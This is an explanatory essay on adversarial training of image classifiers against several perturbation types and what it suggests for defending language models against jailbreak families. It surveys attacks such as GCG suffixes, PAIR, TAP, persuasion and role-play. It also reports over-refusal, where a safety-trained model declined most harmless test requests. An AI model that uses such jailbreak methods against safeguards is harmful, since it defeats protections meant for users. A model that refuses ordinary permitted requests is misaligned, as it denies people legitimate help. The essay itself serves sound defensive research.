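# What multi-attack training of image classifiers predicts for defending language models against many kinds of jailbreak

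## Threat models, attack families and adversarial training

Developers use adversarial training to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. They attack the model while it learns and train it on those attacks. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In both fields, an attacker can use methods that the defender did not have for training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, objected that defences of image classifiers assumed advance knowledge of the attack. They pointed to online advertisers, who alter the pixels of an advertisement to get past ad blockers trained on earlier advertisements.

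Work on training one image classifier against several kinds of attack goes back to 2018, some years before comparable work on language models. What can developers of language models learn from it?

### Adversarial images

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial image as one that the classifier labels differently from the original picture but that looks like the original to a person. Nobody can write human perception down as a formula, so researchers replace the second condition with a perturbation type. This is a defined set of changes that the attacker may make, usually with a budget (ε) small enough that the correct label stays the same. Five types matter for what follows.

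- $\ell_\infty$ noise has a cap on the change to each colour value separately. Every value in the image may move a little, which looks like faint grain over the whole picture.
- $\ell_1$ noise has a cap on the sum of all changes. The attacker can spend the whole budget on a few pixels, which then stand out as specks.
- $\ell_2$ noise has a cap on the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the summed squared changes. Squaring makes large changes expensive, so the result tends to look like a soft, uneven smudge.
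- Rotation and translation tilt and shift the picture, like a photograph laid crookedly on a scanner. Engstrom and colleagues allowed up to 30 degrees of tilt and a shift of about 10% of the image's width or height.
- Elastic warping slides each pixel a short way in step with its neighbours, as if someone had printed the picture on a rubber sheet and pulled gently.

The three noise types permit very different images. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, each with 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. Their $\ell_\infty$ attacker could move every value by 4 steps, a total of 12,288 steps, which is about six times the 2,000 allowed to their $\ell_1$ attacker. The $\ell_1$ attacker could turn seven values from black to full brightness, changing each by more than sixty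 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A classifier trained against one of these attackers gets almost no training on the images the other can produce, and Tramèr and Boneh found that gaining robustness to one type can reduce robustness to another.

Rotations differ even more from noise attacks. A slight rotation looks harmless to a person but changes so many pixels that the original and rotated images are far apart by all three noise measures. When Engstrom and colleagues searched a grid of small rotations and shifts for the worst one, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 3%.

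### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

A defence needs a threat model first: a statement of what an attacker may change, know and aim for. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the first part of that statement as a set $S$ of allowed changes and built the training objective around it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

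Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on the image. The defender solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

For noise, the usual way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows.

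1. Start at a random point inside the allowed set around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of change in the pixels that raises the loss fastest, and take a small step that way.
3. If the step has left the allowed set, go back to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the last two steps a fixed number of times, then update the model on the resulting image with its correct label.

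In symbols, one round of the second and third steps for $\ell_\infty$ noise is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. Every colour value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

The inner attack depends on the perturbation type. For $\ell_2$ noise, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. For $\ell_1$ noise, the steepest step changes only the most sensitive input value, which made the search so slow that Tramèr and Boneh designed a replacement that changes many values at once. Gradient search works poorly for rotations and shifts because it gets stuck at local maxima of the loss, so Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one the model handled worst. A defender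 who wants to cover another perturbation type therefore has to run another inner attack throughout training.

If the loss stays low for every change in $S$, no allowed change fools the model. This is a strong guarantee in principle, but in practice it is only as reliable as the search for harmful changes. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is suggestive, but it cannot rule out rare points with higher loss that the search missed. A model's gradients may also fail to guide the search to successful attacks that do exist, which is called gradient masking. To detect it, evaluators use adaptive attacks, which they design for the specific defence being tested.

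Even a perfect inner search covers only $S$. The min-max objective therefore gives no guarantee against unforeseen attacks, which are attack types that the defender did not use or know of in training.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A chat model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its developers then fine-tune it on example conversations and on judgements, by people or other models, of which of two answers is better. They include harmful requests in this material and reward refusals. In *HarmBench*, a standard test of attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the result a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

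A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers both jailbreaks and adversarial images. The two problems are similar because in both, someone searches for an input that defeats what the developers trained into the model. The threat model takes longer to state for language models. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) defines it by the attacker's access, where the malicious input enters, the type of attack and the goal. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the replies.

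Jailbreaks that share a method form a family. The main ones are these.

- Optimised suffixes are strings that a computer search finds and the attacker appends to the request; the best-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's gradients to guide that search.
- In automated rewriting, a second language model rewords the request in the light of the target's replies, either in successive attempts (PAIR) or along a branching tree of them (TAP).
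- Persuasion attacks, such as PAP, restate the request with the kinds of argument that people use on one another.
- Role-play jailbreaks, many of them written by hand and passed around online, cast the model as a character to whom the usual rules do not apply.
- Translation attacks put the request into a language that refusal training covered thinly.
- Multi-turn attacks approach the harmful goal over several messages, none of which need look alarming alone.

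The min-max objective also applies to language models, but with a different $S$. In *MixAT* (2025), a paper on training against mixed attacks, $S$ is the set of rephrasings of a request, or the set of suffixes an attacker could append to it, instead of the set of small changes to an image. The loss also changes, because a language model has no single correct label. One term makes the harmful answer less likely, another makes a safe answer more likely, and a third preserves ordinary answers to ordinary requests.

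The inner search takes the most computation. Text comes in discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker cannot change it by tiny amounts, as PGD changes a pixel. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG needed 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to repeat for every training example. Continuous attacks avoid this problem by leaving the text unchanged and shifting the vectors into which the model converts it. PGD then works again, often with an $\ell_2$ budget, as for images. However, most of the shifted vectors correspond to no text that anybody could type, so a model may learn to withstand them and still be vulnerable to a reworded sentence.

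### Average and union robustness

The basic measure for language models is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Measuring it requires judging which answers are harmful, and Mazeika and colleagues trained a classifier for this that agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. They also found that changing how much text the target model generates could change the success rates in earlier evaluations by up to 30%, so small differences in success rate between papers mean little.

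With several attack types there are two ways to combine the results. Tramèr and Boneh define both for image classifiers. Write $R(S_i)$ for the share of inputs on which the attacker wins using type $i$. For $n$ types,

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(S_i), \qquad R_{\text{union}} = R(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n).$$

Average robustness is one minus the average error, and union robustness is one minus the union error. Union error assumes the attacker picks the most effective attack type for each input, so it can never be lower than the average error. It is the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker has no reason to stick to one method. For language models, the equivalent is the at-least-one success rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks works.

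Suppose three jailbreak families each succeed on 10 of 100 harmful requests, so the average success rate is 10%. The at-least-one rate is also 10% if all three succeed on the same 10 requests, about 27% if their successes are statistically independent, and 30% if they succeed on 30 different requests. In general, the at-least-one rate can be anywhere from the highest single rate to the sum of the single rates (capped at 100%), so the single rates alone don't determine it.

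*MixAT* reports a case with a wide gap between the average success rate of attacks and the share of requests on which at least one attack works. It tested Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, after training on continuous attacks alone. The test used 40 harmful requests, put to the model directly and through six kinds of jailbreak. Direct requests, GCG suffixes and two sets of attacks built on hand-written jailbreaks each succeeded on 5% of the requests or fewer. Persuasion succeeded on 40%, and PAIR and TAP on 42.5% each. The average over the seven methods is 20%, but at least one method worked on 70% of the requests, or 28 of the 40. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the exact figures are rough, but a gap this large is not an accident of sampling. Adding attacks can raise an at-least-one rate but never lower it, so two such rates are comparable only when they cover the same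 list of attacks.

To tell whether training on several attack types has made a model less robust to any one of them, researchers usually compare it with specialist models, each trained against a single perturbation type or jailbreak family. Tramèr and Boneh's ideal is a single model that matches each specialist's robustness to the attack type that specialist was trained against. At best, the ideal model's union error would equal the largest of the specialists' errors, which happens when every attack succeeds on the same inputs.

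### Over-refusal

A chat model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so any claim of robustness has to be reported alongside the rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For image classifiers, the comparable measure is accuracy on unaltered images. Kang and colleagues saw that accuracy drop from 86.7% with normal training to 70.8% under their heaviest $\ell_\infty$ training.

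Standard tests of ability can miss the over-refusal that adversarial training causes. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 against GCG suffixes. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while a similar chat model scored 6.5, and they concluded that such training can preserve general performance. *MixAT* later reported R2D2's results on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests meant to expose over-refusal. R2D2 complied with 33.6% of them, while the undefended Zephyr-7B complied with 98.8%. Yet both models scored about 56% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. GCG failed against R2D2 on all 40 harmful requests tested, but some of that robustness may come from the model having learned to refuse almost anything that sounded dangerous.

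## One image classifier trained against several perturbation types, 2018 to 2019

By 2018, researchers had classifiers that resisted one perturbation type well, at least on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had reported more than 89% accuracy on it under their strongest $\ell_\infty$ attacks and judged secure neural networks to be "within reach". Other MNIST models resisted other noise types or rotations. These results suggested that a single model might resist all these perturbations. But Tramèr and Boneh note that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type, may resist neither, because an attack that fools one classifier can change the combined output.

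In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested an existing defence, the published model of Mądry and colleagues, against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_0$ noise. The $\ell_0$ budget is the number of pixels the attacker may change. They also built a classifier called ABS (analysis by synthesis), which has one generative network per digit, trained to learn what images of that digit look like. To classify an image, ABS searches each of the ten networks for the closest image it can produce and picks the digit whose network explains the input best. A variant, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white.

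| Accuracy under attack on MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, limit 0.3 | $\ell_2$, budget 1.5 | $\ell_0$, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Ordinary network with rounded pixels | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The adversarially trained model did worse under $\ell_0$ attacks than an undefended network, which kept 19% accuracy. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 gave an ordinary network much of the $\ell_\infty$ protection that adversarial training did. Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black (0) or white (1), so a change of 0.3 cannot move them past the midpoint. An $\ell_2$ attacker can concentrate the budget on fewer pixels and push each just past the midpoint, and rounding then turns a change of about 0.5 into a change of about 1. This helps explain why Binary ABS gained so much against $\ell_\infty$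 noise and lost so much against $\ell_2$ noise.

Neither version of ABS was strong on both. Union robustness over the three types could be at most 8% for ABS and 39% for Binary ABS. The 8% partly reflects where the limit was set, because half of the successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks on ABS needed changes of 0.23 or more, and a slightly lower limit would have made the model look much better. However, attackers cannot compute exact gradients for ABS, which Schott and colleagues acknowledged might have given it an unfair advantage.

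These results left open whether a better design could have both kinds of robustness, though there was some theoretical reason to doubt it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, had proved a trade-off between robustness under different norms for data on two concentric spheres. Tramèr and Boneh then found a simpler task with the same trade-off and extended the argument to rotations.

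### A task in which no classifier resists both noise types

The task comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, who used it to show a conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Each example has a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}, \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

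The strong feature usually matches the label. Each weak feature is a noisy number only slightly correlated with the label, but a classifier that adds up thousands of them can be very accurate.

Take $d = 10{,}000$ weak features and $\alpha = 2$, so that $\eta = 0.02$. For an example with label $+1$, the sum of the weak features has a mean of $10{,}000 \times 0.02 = 200$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The mean is two standard deviations above zero, so the sign of the sum matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

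An attacker who adds $\ell_1$ noise with a total size of 2 can lower the sum by at most 2. Its mean then falls from 200 to 198, and accuracy hardly changes. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a limit of 0.04 per feature can lower all 10,000 weak features by 0.04 each, which lowers the sum by 400. Its mean then falls from 200 to −200, and the classifier is wrong about 97.7% of the time.

The strong feature has the opposite weakness. A change of 0.04 reduces a value of 1 to 0.96 without changing its sign, but the $\ell_1$ attacker can use the whole budget on this one feature and turn $+1$ into $-1$. With $p_0 = 0.95$, two simple classifiers compare as follows.

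| Classifier | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ noise, limit 0.04 | $\ell_1$ noise, budget 2 | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sign of the summed weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |

Each classifier does very well against one of the two attacks, but no better than chance on average over both. Combining the two sets of features can't improve on this, because Theorem 1 of Tramèr and Boneh shows that every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 when the $\ell_\infty$ limit is $2\eta$ and the $\ell_1$ limit is 2.

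The proof shows that the two attackers can produce the same distribution of inputs from examples with opposite labels. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker starts from an example with label $+1$ and lowers each weak feature by $2\eta$. The weak features then have exactly the distribution for label $-1$, while the strong feature keeps the distribution for label $+1$. The $\ell_1$ attacker gets the same result by starting from an example with label $-1$ and reversing its strong feature. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so it loses as much accuracy on one attacker's examples as it gains on the other's.

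Write $p_{+-}$ for the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ when the strong feature comes from label $+1$ and the weak ones from label $-1$, and $p_{-+}$ for the reverse combination. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$A_\infty = \tfrac12\left(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}\right), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac12\left(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-}\right),$$

which add up to exactly 1. The attackers in this calculation use fixed changes. Real attackers, who choose the worst change for each example, do at least as much damage, so the average accuracy can never exceed 1/2. Union robustness can't exceed it either. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers $+1$ already achieves an average of 1/2.

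Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations, meaning that robustness to one type implies vulnerability to the other. More training data or a larger network would not help, because the attacked examples no longer contain the information needed to tell the labels apart. The argument only works if attackers push examples in both directions, from $+1$ to $-1$ and from $-1$ to $+1$, whereas a jailbreak attacker only wants to turn refusals into answers.

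Rotations and shifts conflict with $\ell_\infty$ noise in nearly the same way. For Theorem 2, the features lie on a grid like pixels, and a small rotation or shift swaps the strong feature into one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $7 \times 7 = 49$ positions. The strong feature is also slightly noisy now, with a mean of $y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\alpha$. A classifier can defend against these moves by ignoring all $N$ positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but $\ell_\infty$ noise then defeats it. If it relies on the strong feature instead, a rotation can hide that feature among the weak ones. The theorem puts the average error of any classifier at

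$$R_{\text{avg}} \ge \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

The correction term reflects how well the attacker can hide the strong feature. One value near 1 is hard to pick out among $N$ values that fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1, especially as $N$ grows. For $N = 49$, $\alpha = 2$ and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh estimated numerically that any single classifier has an average error of about 42.5% or more across the two attacks, even though a classifier specialized for either attack can have an error below 10% on it.

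### Two training rules and what they cost on real images

To measure the trade-off on real images, Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training with two rules. Under both, the trainer runs every attack on each image, so the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types. The "max" rule trains the model only on the result with the highest loss, to reduce union error. The "avg" rule trains it on the average loss across all the results, to reduce average error.

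An ideal single model would have union robustness equal to the lowest accuracy of any specialist against the perturbation type it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, for example, the specialists kept 71.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise and 66.2% under $\ell_1$ noise, so the ideal is 66.2%. The table compares this ideal with the union robustness that each model reached on 1,000 test images. The last column shows the highest union robustness of any specialist.

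| Data and attacks | Ideal | "Max" rule | "Avg" rule | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 66.2% | 61.1% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation-translation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 8.7% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation-translation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.9% | 6.8% |

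The jointly trained models fell short of the ideal in all four settings, by about 5 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on MNIST with rotations and 19 on MNIST with three noise types. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a sampling margin of plus or minus two to three points, so the CIFAR-10 gaps are real but their exact size is uncertain. The jointly trained models still beat every specialist on the union of attacks in all four settings, and in three of them by a wide margin. In one setting with both $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotations, the jointly trained model scored 83.8% and a specialist scored 0.2%.

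The remaining failures overlapped heavily. The CIFAR-10 model trained with the max rule withstood $\ell_\infty$ noise on 65.7% of the images and $\ell_1$ noise on 62.5%. If the two results had been independent, it would have withstood both on about 41% of the images. It actually withstood both on 61.1%, so it withstood $\ell_\infty$ noise on almost every image where it withstood $\ell_1$ noise. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack. The overlap also means that the attacker gained little from being able to choose between attacks. Most of the loss came from weaker protection against each type separately. Compared with models trained against one type alone, accuracy fell 5.3 points under $\ell_\infty$ noise and 3.7 points under $\ell_1$ noise.

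The shortfall may have been unavoidable, as in the two-feature task, or training may have missed a better solution. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 models classified 100% of their attacked training images correctly, so they had enough capacity to fit both attacks at once, but the protection did not carry over to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the models may have memorised the training images because they failed to find features robust to both attacks.

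The other observation is that rotated CIFAR-10 images have black areas where the picture no longer fills the frame. A simple system could detect those areas and send such images to the rotation specialist and all others to the $\ell_\infty$ specialist. It would match both specialists and reach an average robustness of about 77%. Training with the avg rule, which is meant to maximize this average, reached only 73.0%. Since a better model exists, at least part of that gap must come from the training method.

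### Why three noise types failed on MNIST

MNIST is the easier dataset, so the most surprising result was that the classifier stayed correct under all three perturbation types on only about 50% of MNIST images (its union robustness). Gradient masking was part of the cause, and Tramèr and Boneh traced it to a few filters in the network's first layer.

A model trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise with a limit of 0.3 learns filters of the form

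$$z = \max\bigl(0,\; a\,(x - 0.3)\bigr), \qquad a > 0.$$

These filters output zero for any pixel value up to 0.3, and their output rises above that. Most MNIST pixels are black background, with value 0. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can raise them to 0.3 at most, which leaves the filters' output at zero, so the attack has little effect and the protection against this perturbation type is real.

An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can raise a single pixel well above 0.3 and switch the filter on. However, the gradient through the filter is exactly zero until the pixel passes the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow when its search begins.

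Tramèr and Boneh exposed the problem by adding attacks that use only the model's final label, not its gradients. One of them, Schott and colleagues' Pointwise Attack, adds black and white specks to an image until the model misclassifies it, then restores as many pixels as it can without correcting the error. The model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ noise kept 78.1% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack with PGD, but only 14.0% under a gradient-free $\ell_2$ attack. For $\ell_1$ noise, its accuracy was 66.9% under the main gradient attack and 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack. Gradient attacks alone would have made this model look robust to noise types it had never trained on.

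Gradient masking did more harm when training combined the three attacks. Models trained only on $\ell_1$ or only on $\ell_2$ noise did not learn the threshold filters and became genuinely robust to their own type. This was partly luck, because the filters would have lowered their training loss: the $\ell_\infty$ specialist scored 78.1% against $\ell_2$ PGD, higher than the $\ell_2$ specialist's 74.7%. Once $\ell_\infty$ attacks were added, the model learned the filters to resist them, but the filters also masked the gradients that the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training attacks relied on. The training loss fell without a matching gain in robustness. The model trained with the max rule had 75.7% accuracy against $\ell_2$ PGD but 56.0% against all the $\ell_2$ attacks together.

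The masked gradients can't account for the whole failure. Under $\ell_\infty$ noise, where PGD works properly, the same model kept 71.7% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for the $\ell_\infty$ specialist, so it had also lost some real protection. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on gradient-free attacks, which take a lot of computation, or extending defences with mathematical guarantees to several perturbation types. Those guarantees were much weaker than the robustness that adversarial training achieved in tests.

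Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found a way to improve the search that takes less compute. The max rule runs a separate attack for each noise type and compares the results at the end. Their method, multi steepest descent, runs a single attack that tries one move of each noise type at every step, keeps the result with the highest loss and continues from there. It can therefore reach images that none of the separate attacks would have visited.

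On MNIST with the same three budgets, the method of Maini and colleagues reached a union robustness of 58.4%. Their own versions of the max and avg rules reached 42.1% and 34.9%, lower than the results of Tramèr and Boneh, and both rules were very sensitive to training settings. Only 10% of the settings they tried for the max rule gave a union robustness above 40%. Nearly all the models appeared more than 50% robust until the evaluation included a gradient-free attack. Maini and colleagues again found threshold filters in the weaker models and fewer in their own. The weakest of their three specialists kept 69.2%, so better training closed some of the gap but left about 11 points. Most of the remaining loss was in $\ell_\infty$ robustness, where their model reached 62.7% and the specialist reached 90.3%.

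On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the jointly trained model kept 48.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise, against 50.7% for the specialist, and 64.3% under $\ell_2$ noise, against 61.6%. Under $\ell_1$ noise it kept 53.0%, while the specialist fell to 7.9% because it had only learned to withstand the gradient attack used in its training. Specialists are therefore a fair baseline only if their own training worked. The results also show that training on three types sacrificed very little robustness on these images, at these perturbation budgets, once the search for attacks was good enough. The jointly trained model's union robustness was 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the avg rule and 34.9% for the max rule, which had been the better of those two on MNIST.

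### Attacks that mix two perturbation types

Union robustness is measured against an attacker who picks one perturbation type per image. A real attacker could combine types, for example by rotating a picture slightly and then adding a little noise. Tramèr and Boneh studied a restricted version of this, the affine attack, in which the attacker may use a fraction $\beta$ of the full allowance for one type and $1-\beta$ of the full allowance for another, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

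An attacker gains nothing by splitting the noise budget between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise against a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and takes the sign. This is because the damage from each kind of noise is proportional to its budget. If full $\ell_\infty$ noise lowers the score by $a$ and full $\ell_1$ noise lowers it by $b$, then giving a fraction $\beta$ of the budget to $\ell_\infty$ noise and the rest to $\ell_1$ noise lowers it by at most $\beta a + (1-\beta) b$, which is never more than the larger of $a$ and $b$.

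Rotations are different because their damage does not grow in proportion to the budget used. In the two-feature task, the most harmful of the 49 positions for the strong feature may be right beside its original place. The attacker then needs only 2/49 of the rotation budget to do the most harm rotation can do, and has about 96% of the noise budget left. By Theorem 4, the affine attack is strictly stronger than a free choice between rotation and $\ell_\infty$ noise for linear classifiers that give the strong feature the largest weight and all the weak ones positive weights.

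The measurements agreed with this analysis. The models in the table below are those trained with the max rule.

| Data and attacks | Attacker picks one type per image | Attacker splits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |

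Mixing two kinds of noise lowered accuracy by only 3 points, which fits the idea that the network behaves almost linearly close to each image. Mixing noise with rotation lowered it by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 points on MNIST. These models had trained on both types of perturbation, but never on a combination of them.

When a classifier is not linear, an attacker who combines two kinds of noise can reduce its accuracy to chance. Tramèr and Boneh showed this in the two-feature task with slightly different budgets. Keep $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, but let the $\ell_\infty$ limit be 0.03 and the $\ell_1$ budget 3, and let the strong feature be right 97.7% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits the harm from changing it, can then keep at least 65% accuracy if the attacker must choose one type of noise. An attacker who splits the budget can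 use two thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ limit to remove the lean of 0.02 from every weak feature and a third of the $\ell_1$ budget to set the strong feature to zero. No feature then depends on the label, so every classifier falls to 50%. The example also shows that mutual exclusion is sensitive to the budgets. The $\ell_\infty$ limit is a quarter smaller than in Theorem 1, which makes useful union robustness possible even though the $\ell_1$ budget is larger.

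The split budget is mathematically convenient, but Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) objected in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* that it limits the attacker unreasonably. A person can still recognise a picture after a full rotation and full $\ell_\infty$ noise, so they allowed the attacker both. This gives the attacker more total freedom than the union does, so some fall in accuracy is to be expected. Models trained with a version of the max rule did far worse under the combined attacks than against the stronger single type, with accuracy falling from 91.25% to 44.52% on MNIST and from 49.86% to 14.25% on CIFAR-10.

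Training on combinations recovered much of the loss. For each training image, Rowe and colleagues randomly applied noise, a rotation or both. Under combined attacks, these models kept 61.74% accuracy on MNIST and 35.33% on CIFAR-10, and their union robustness was within one percentage point of that of models trained without combinations. However, the defender had to anticipate the combination, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of perturbation types.

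### From the two-feature task to real pictures

The theorems prove that some classification tasks force a choice between kinds of robustness, but not that recognising digits or photographs is one of them. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesise that classifiers learn superficial statistics of images that behave somewhat like the strong and weak features. People read a digit correctly when it is tilted or grainy, so the pictures contain features that survive both changes, even if current training fails to find them.

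The size of the measured losses is also evidence against a strict reading. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_1$ specialist kept 53.4% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise, which it had never trained on, although the $\ell_\infty$ specialist kept only 16.4% under $\ell_1$ noise. If robustness to the two were mutually exclusive at the budgets tested, training on one would have destroyed robustness to the other. Joint training fell about 5 points short of the ideal, whereas the loss on the two-feature task would have been nearly total. With a different training objective, Rowe and colleagues reduced the gap for $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotations to 1.5 points on MNIST and about 3 on CIFAR-10. The evidence from real images therefore supports a moderate loss that depends on the attacks, the budgets and the quality of training, and better methods have repeatedly reduced it.

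The stronger reading persists in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which treats mutually exclusive perturbations as a fundamental limitation. The paper measures conflict among 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, starting from a model already robust to $\ell_\infty$ noise. Training on noise attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change recognisable properties of a picture, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to noise. Across all the attacks, the gains and losses summed to slightly below zero (−0.355). This is evidence of one-sided interference, whereas mutual exclusivity would require robustness to each type to reduce robustness to the other.

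## The compute cost of each added perturbation type, 2019 to 2022

Each update in ordinary classifier training takes one forward pass, which computes the loss on a batch of images, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients of that loss. PGD needs another pair of passes for every attack step, because the gradient changes whenever the image does. With $k$ attack steps for each of $n$ perturbation types, the max and avg rules therefore add about $n \times k$ pairs of passes to each update. For $k = 10$, the count is as follows.

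| Perturbation types | Pairs of passes for the attacks | Total with the update itself | Relative to one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 31 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 90 | 91 | 8.3 |

Measured training times are close to this count. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020), ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 0.4 hours, while training a specialist took 4.5 hours for $\ell_\infty$, 3.7 for $\ell_2$ and 8.1 for $\ell_1$. The three specialists took 16.3 hours in total, the same as one model trained on all three types with the max rule.

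The compute needed to add a perturbation type depends on how much its attack uses. $\ell_1$ attacks need more steps than other noise attacks. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) used 15 steps for $\ell_1$ noise and 5 for each of the other two noise types on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One epoch, a full run through the training images, took 20 hours with $\ell_1$ noise and about 6 with either of the others. Rotations need less compute, since trying ten random ones takes ten forward passes and no backward passes.

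### One attack that compares every noise type at each step

Multi steepest descent, the method of Maini and colleagues, saves some of this work by using one gradient for all the noise types. At step $t$ the trainer computes the gradient at the current perturbation $\delta^{t}$ and makes one candidate for each type $p$:

$$\delta_p^{t+1} = \Pi_p\left(\delta^{t} + v_p(\delta^{t})\right), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}} L\left(\theta,\, x+\delta_p^{t+1},\, y\right).$$

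Here $v_p$ is the steepest step of a fixed size under norm $p$, and $\Pi_p$ is the projection onto the budget for perturbation type $p$. Finding the worst candidate takes one forward pass per candidate.

Each step of multi steepest descent takes $n$ forward passes and one backward pass, while the max rule needs $n$ of both. If the two kinds of pass take equally long, a step takes $(n+1)/2$ times as long as in single-type training, or 2 times for three types and 5 times for nine. The time still grows with every added type, but about half as fast as under the max rule. Croce and Hein's measurement matches this estimate, with three noise types taking about twice the single-type training time. Madaan and colleagues, however, found multi steepest descent no faster than the max rule, at 16.7 hours compared with 16.3. The number of steps may explain the disagreement, since the combined attack loses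 its speed advantage if it takes more steps than the separate ones.

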